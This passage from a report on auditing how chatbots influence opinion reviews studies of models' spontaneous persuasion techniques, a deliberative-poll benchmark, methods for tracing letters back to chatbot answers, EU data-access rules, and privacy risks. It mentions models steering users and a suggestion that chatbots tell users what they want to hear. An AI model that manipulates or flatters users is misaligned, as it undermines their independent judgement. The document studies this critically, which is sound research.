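Opposing political campaigns also partly cancel each other out, whereas AI advice may push nearly everyone the same way. In the trial by Gorodnichenko and Heil, the AI generally told people to spend less, though nobody had set out to cut household spending. If 10 million households took such advice and each spent $20 less a month, shops would lose $200 million a month in sales. Economists would struggle to find that loss in national figures, and no opinion poll would record it.

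That example assumes that people would start such a conversation on their own and heed the answer outside a survey. This trial also enforced exposure, by assigning people to talk to the AI about inflation, so it can't show how many would do either. Kalla's trial came closer to ordinary use and found very little effect, but it tested covert arguments, not advice that people had asked for. People who ask for advice, such as how to manage a tight budget or object to a bus lane, have already decided to listen.

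## Who could audit this influence, and with what data?

People often ask chatbots questions without wanting to be persuaded. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested how often five models use persuasive techniques on them anyway.

The study used 40 popular questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing back or venting, and the model under test replied. Each combination of question, style and model ran once with minimal instructions and once with an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models tested, then labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

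With minimal instructions, the models used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. They made logical appeals in 68.9% of replies and used framing (presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out) in 34.3%. Among 372 highly upvoted human comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. The models used encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall.

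The rate of almost 100% probably reflects how broad the list is. For example, a chatbot makes a logical appeal when it explains why a bus lane might divert delivery vans, and without those reasons its answer would be poor.

When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing became much more common, and the share of replies that prompted the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. Poungpeth and colleagues' conclusion that everyday conversations bear little resemblance to those in which researchers try to maximise persuasion seems too strong, since logical appeals and framing were the two most common techniques in both. But fewer prompts to reflect could matter to someone still making up their mind.

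The audit measured attempts at persuasion, not their effects. The "user" was a program with no beliefs to change, and Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message can contain a persuasion technique without being persuasive. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the prominence of evidence in a conversation was almost unrelated to how much people's views changed. Counting how often a model uses these techniques can still show whether a new version behaves differently from the old one, and it requires no data about real people.

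### Comparing chatbots with informed discussion

To judge whether a model's influence is acceptable, an auditor needs data on how it affects real people and a benchmark to compare that effect with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes as the benchmark the deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. The change in their answers suggests what the public would think with more time and information.

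Hewitt and colleagues took results for 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and chatbots. The researchers then had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, without telling the models to persuade anyone. About three-quarters of participants discussed a set of the proposals, and a control group talked about travel.

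Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. If the two were unrelated, a link that strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for the proposals about chatbots. The control group showed no link, but it had only about a thousand people, which would have made one harder to detect. The six models had similar effects.

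Deliberation also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chats did not detectably change it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

People who disagree about climate policy can still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to discuss it, which makes the poll attractive as a benchmark. But the poll is fair because of its balanced material, opposing participants and competing experts, while the benchmark compares only how opinions changed. If a deliberative poll raised support for the Mill Road bus lane by 6 points, a chatbot that produced the same rise by inventing a cyclist's death would match the poll just as well as one that did it by describing traffic counts accurately.

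A chatbot could also differ from the poll for a good reason, such as having a newer traffic count than the briefing material. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially those that would benefit the company behind the model. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They also acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into the briefings, and that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy.

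The comparison is therefore more useful for detecting possible problems than for confirming that a model's influence is sound. If a model repeatedly moves people in the opposite direction from informed discussion, somebody should find out why. An auditor still has to check whether the model's claims are true even when it moves people in the same direction. Most local decisions have no deliberative poll to compare with.

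### Who holds what

Neither of these audits followed an argument out of the conversation. To do that, an auditor would have to combine records from several parties.

| | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot provider | Questions, answers, times, model versions, and results of its own randomised tests | What users believe, and what they do with an answer after copying it |
| Social media platform or council website | Submitted text, its date, and sometimes who opened it | The chat behind the text |
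| User | Chat history, drafts and their own opinions | Reliable memory of which ideas were theirs |
| Outside researcher | Public text, answers to test questions, surveys and donated chats | Everybody else's chats |

### Matching a letter to a stored answer

A provider could search its stored answers for the text of the Mill Road letter. It could, for example, split every answer into overlapping runs of eight words, store a short fingerprint of each run in an index, and look up the letter's runs there. A 150-word letter contains 143 runs. If the resident changes a quarter of the words at random, about 10% of the runs (0.75⁸) stay intact, leaving about 14 matches.

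Fourteen matches would be strong evidence if the search ignores stock phrases such as "I am writing to object to the proposed". OpenAI's watermark detector found only 17% of texts after a similar amount of editing. Matching can work better because the provider has the original to compare with. Unlike a watermark, the stored chat would also show whether the resident or the model first mentioned the vans.

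This method fails when someone thoroughly rewords the text. The neighbour's sentence about lorries and kids, for example, shares no run of eight words with the chatbot's answer. The provider could search by meaning instead, but many conversations about bus lanes will contain the same point. If the provider stored 10 billion answers and its search wrongly matched one in a million, each letter would produce 10,000 wrong matches.

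Even a word-for-word match can mislead. Two residents who ask the same question may get nearly identical answers, so the search might find the wrong person's chat. Or the resident may have written the letter first and pasted it in for proofreading, and then the chatbot's answer would mostly repeat the resident's own sentences. Somebody would have to read the whole conversation to check for this.

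If a provider deletes chats after 30 days, it will have nothing to search when the council asks two months later, after a vote. The provider could keep the fingerprints after deleting the text, but then anyone who guessed a sentence could test whether it had been in a chat, so the deletion would be incomplete. A model that runs on the resident's own computer may leave no record with any company. Finding no match is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the letter unaided.

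The greatest danger comes from successful searches, because a service that lets a council check letters against chatbot conversations could also let a government look for the author of an anonymous leaflet. Even a yes-or-no answer would disclose something about a private conversation. Giving the council only a rough total, such as "about 200 of your 1,000 letters match", would be safer. It would show roughly how much of the consultation came from one company's chatbot without identifying anyone.

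### Access under European law

Researchers can request some company data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The data-access rules apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT received this designation on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will have to assess risks, including those to elections, and undergo independent audits.

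Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can get data that is already publicly accessible on a service, and vetted researchers can apply for data that is not (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. Public data would rarely be enough for studying a chatbot, since most conversations are private.

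To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the work, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to civic discourse or elections, so a study of a single local issue, such as a bus lane, would not qualify. A national regulator normally decides within 80 working days and may require researchers to analyse the data in a secure system without taking a copy. Companies can ask for changes to a request, but commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal.

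These rules may not cover the conversations that matter most. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on its 159.1 million search users in the EU. But a chatbot can answer without searching the web, as it may well have done for the Mill Road resident. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but the question is still open.

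Access has been slow for every kind of service. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One early applicant, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wants to know how Google's AI-written search summaries affect traffic to other websites. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. Regulators still had not approved any application for non-public data in mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026).

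*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the system opened. Nearly four months later, Ireland's regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. It did not even accept their proof that they were researchers, because the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

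Strict checks are reasonable for data this sensitive, but they make it hard to study an argument while it is still spreading. Researchers also need a separate application for each platform, as Bruns notes, so following an argument from ChatGPT to TikTok would take two. They would then have to match the same people across both datasets, which would make the project more intrusive.

Outsiders might do better to request the results of tests in which a company gives different versions of its service to random groups of users. Bruns reports that researchers have asked platforms for data on such tests. If OpenAI had randomly given some users a version of ChatGPT that offered more counterarguments, outsiders could estimate the effect on beliefs just by surveying both groups.

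Access to social media data is also difficult in Britain, which is outside the EU. A British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

### An audit from end to end

The study design below was invented for this report, as were all its figures. A university and a chatbot provider recruit residents of several towns that are planning bus lanes. The residents agree to let researchers log their chats about local issues, collect what they write afterwards and survey them.

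1. When a resident asks for arguments against the bus lane, a coin toss decides whether the chatbot offers the point about delivery vans passing a school or a point about shops losing their loading bays. Transport engineers have checked that both are sound, and people in a pilot study found them equally convincing. If the pilot was wrong and one argument is much better, the results will partly reflect its quality.
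2. The software records which argument appeared and whether the resident had already mentioned vans before the toss. This establishes exposure, although a resident may not read everything on the screen. People may also ask different questions because they know about the log.
3. A week later, residents share whatever they have written to the council. Judges who don't know the groups find the point about vans in 52% of letters from the vans group and 30% from the loading-bay group. The 22-point difference is transmission caused by the chatbot. The estimate could be wrong if one group is more willing to share its letters, or too low if the groups talk to each other.
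4. Other people, who know nothing about the groups or the AI, each read one letter and rate how likely vans are to divert past the school. Researchers compare the letters by the writer's original group, including letters that leave the argument out. Comparing only letters with and without the vans would also compare two kinds of writer.
5. A month later, researchers recontact all the writers and readers, including those who missed an earlier survey. They ask what people now believe, whether they repeated either argument, and where they think it came from. The answers measure persistence and source memory, but dropout can distort both.
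6. Everyone then chooses whether £1 goes to a campaign for safer school crossings or a fund for local shops. A difference between the groups would show that the choice of argument affected a decision, though a very small one.

The coin toss lets auditors trace an argument without a watermark or anyone's memory. The comparison shows that about 22 in every 100 letters from the vans group make the point about the vans because of the chatbot, however much the writers reworded it. Nobody can say which letters these are, because many residents would think of the vans unaided.

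The effect on readers would be much harder to detect. If reading about the vans raised a reader's rating by 10 points, the two groups' average ratings would be only 2.2 points apart, because only 22 letters in 100 differ. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that difference would take about 2,000 readers per group, and more if several people read the same letter.

Both groups receive an argument against the bus lane, so support could fall equally in both and the comparison would show no effect. The design can measure influence on a specific belief, such as whether vans will divert, because the group given the loading-bay argument shows what people believe without the argument about vans. To measure the chatbot's effect on support for the bus lane, researchers would need a third group that writes without the chatbot.

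The audit also couldn't explain one council's vote. Researchers could give many panels of former councillors different sets of letters and have them vote, but these mock votes wouldn't affect anyone's street.

The provider shouldn't run the audit alone, since it has an interest in the result. It could randomly choose which of the two arguments each user sees and keep the chat logs, while a university publishes the analysis plan in advance and runs the surveys. If each user had a code number, the university could match chat logs to survey answers without learning names. Researchers could also use test accounts to check that the chatbot chooses between the arguments at random.

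### Tracing as surveillance

A serious objection to such an audit is that it would record how people reach their political opinions. People ask chatbots half-formed and embarrassing questions that they would never put in a letter. Anyone who could link those questions to later letters and decisions would know a great deal about how to influence each person. People who expected this might stop asking. It is also unclear why a council needs to know where an argument came from. If the argument is that vans will divert, the council can check by studying the traffic.

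Informed consent is a good answer to privacy concerns when people volunteer for a study with a clear purpose and an end date, but a weak one when "consent" means a line in a chatbot's terms of service. Volunteers' chats can also contain details about a spouse or neighbour who did not consent.

Publishing only totals protects people better, but small changes in a total can still expose someone. Suppose a council learns that 12 of 40 letters match a chatbot's answers. If it adds one letter and the total rises to 13, it knows the new letter matched. Adding a little random noise to each total would hide this. But the provider would still hold the original chats, which a leak or a court order could reveal.

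Auditors can test chatbots without reading private chats. They could ask several chatbots about Mill Road thousands of times, count the arguments and check whether the claims are true. That would reveal false claims and one-sided answers, but not whether anybody believed them.

Combining these methods gives a rough estimate of influence without following individuals. Suppose a provider reports that 10,000 people in a region asked about bus lanes, 60% of answers in tests mention diverted vans, and an experiment with volunteers finds that this argument lowers support for the lanes by 3 points. About 6,000 people would have seen the argument, and their support would have fallen by 3 points on average. The estimate depends on volunteers responding like everyone else, which researchers could partly check by comparing different kinds of volunteer.

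The risk of surveillance is reason enough not to let councils look up individual letters. Such searches could expose people's private conversations, and would at best show where an argument came from. Experiments with informed volunteers raise much less concern because they reveal less about any one person, and they provide better evidence of influence.
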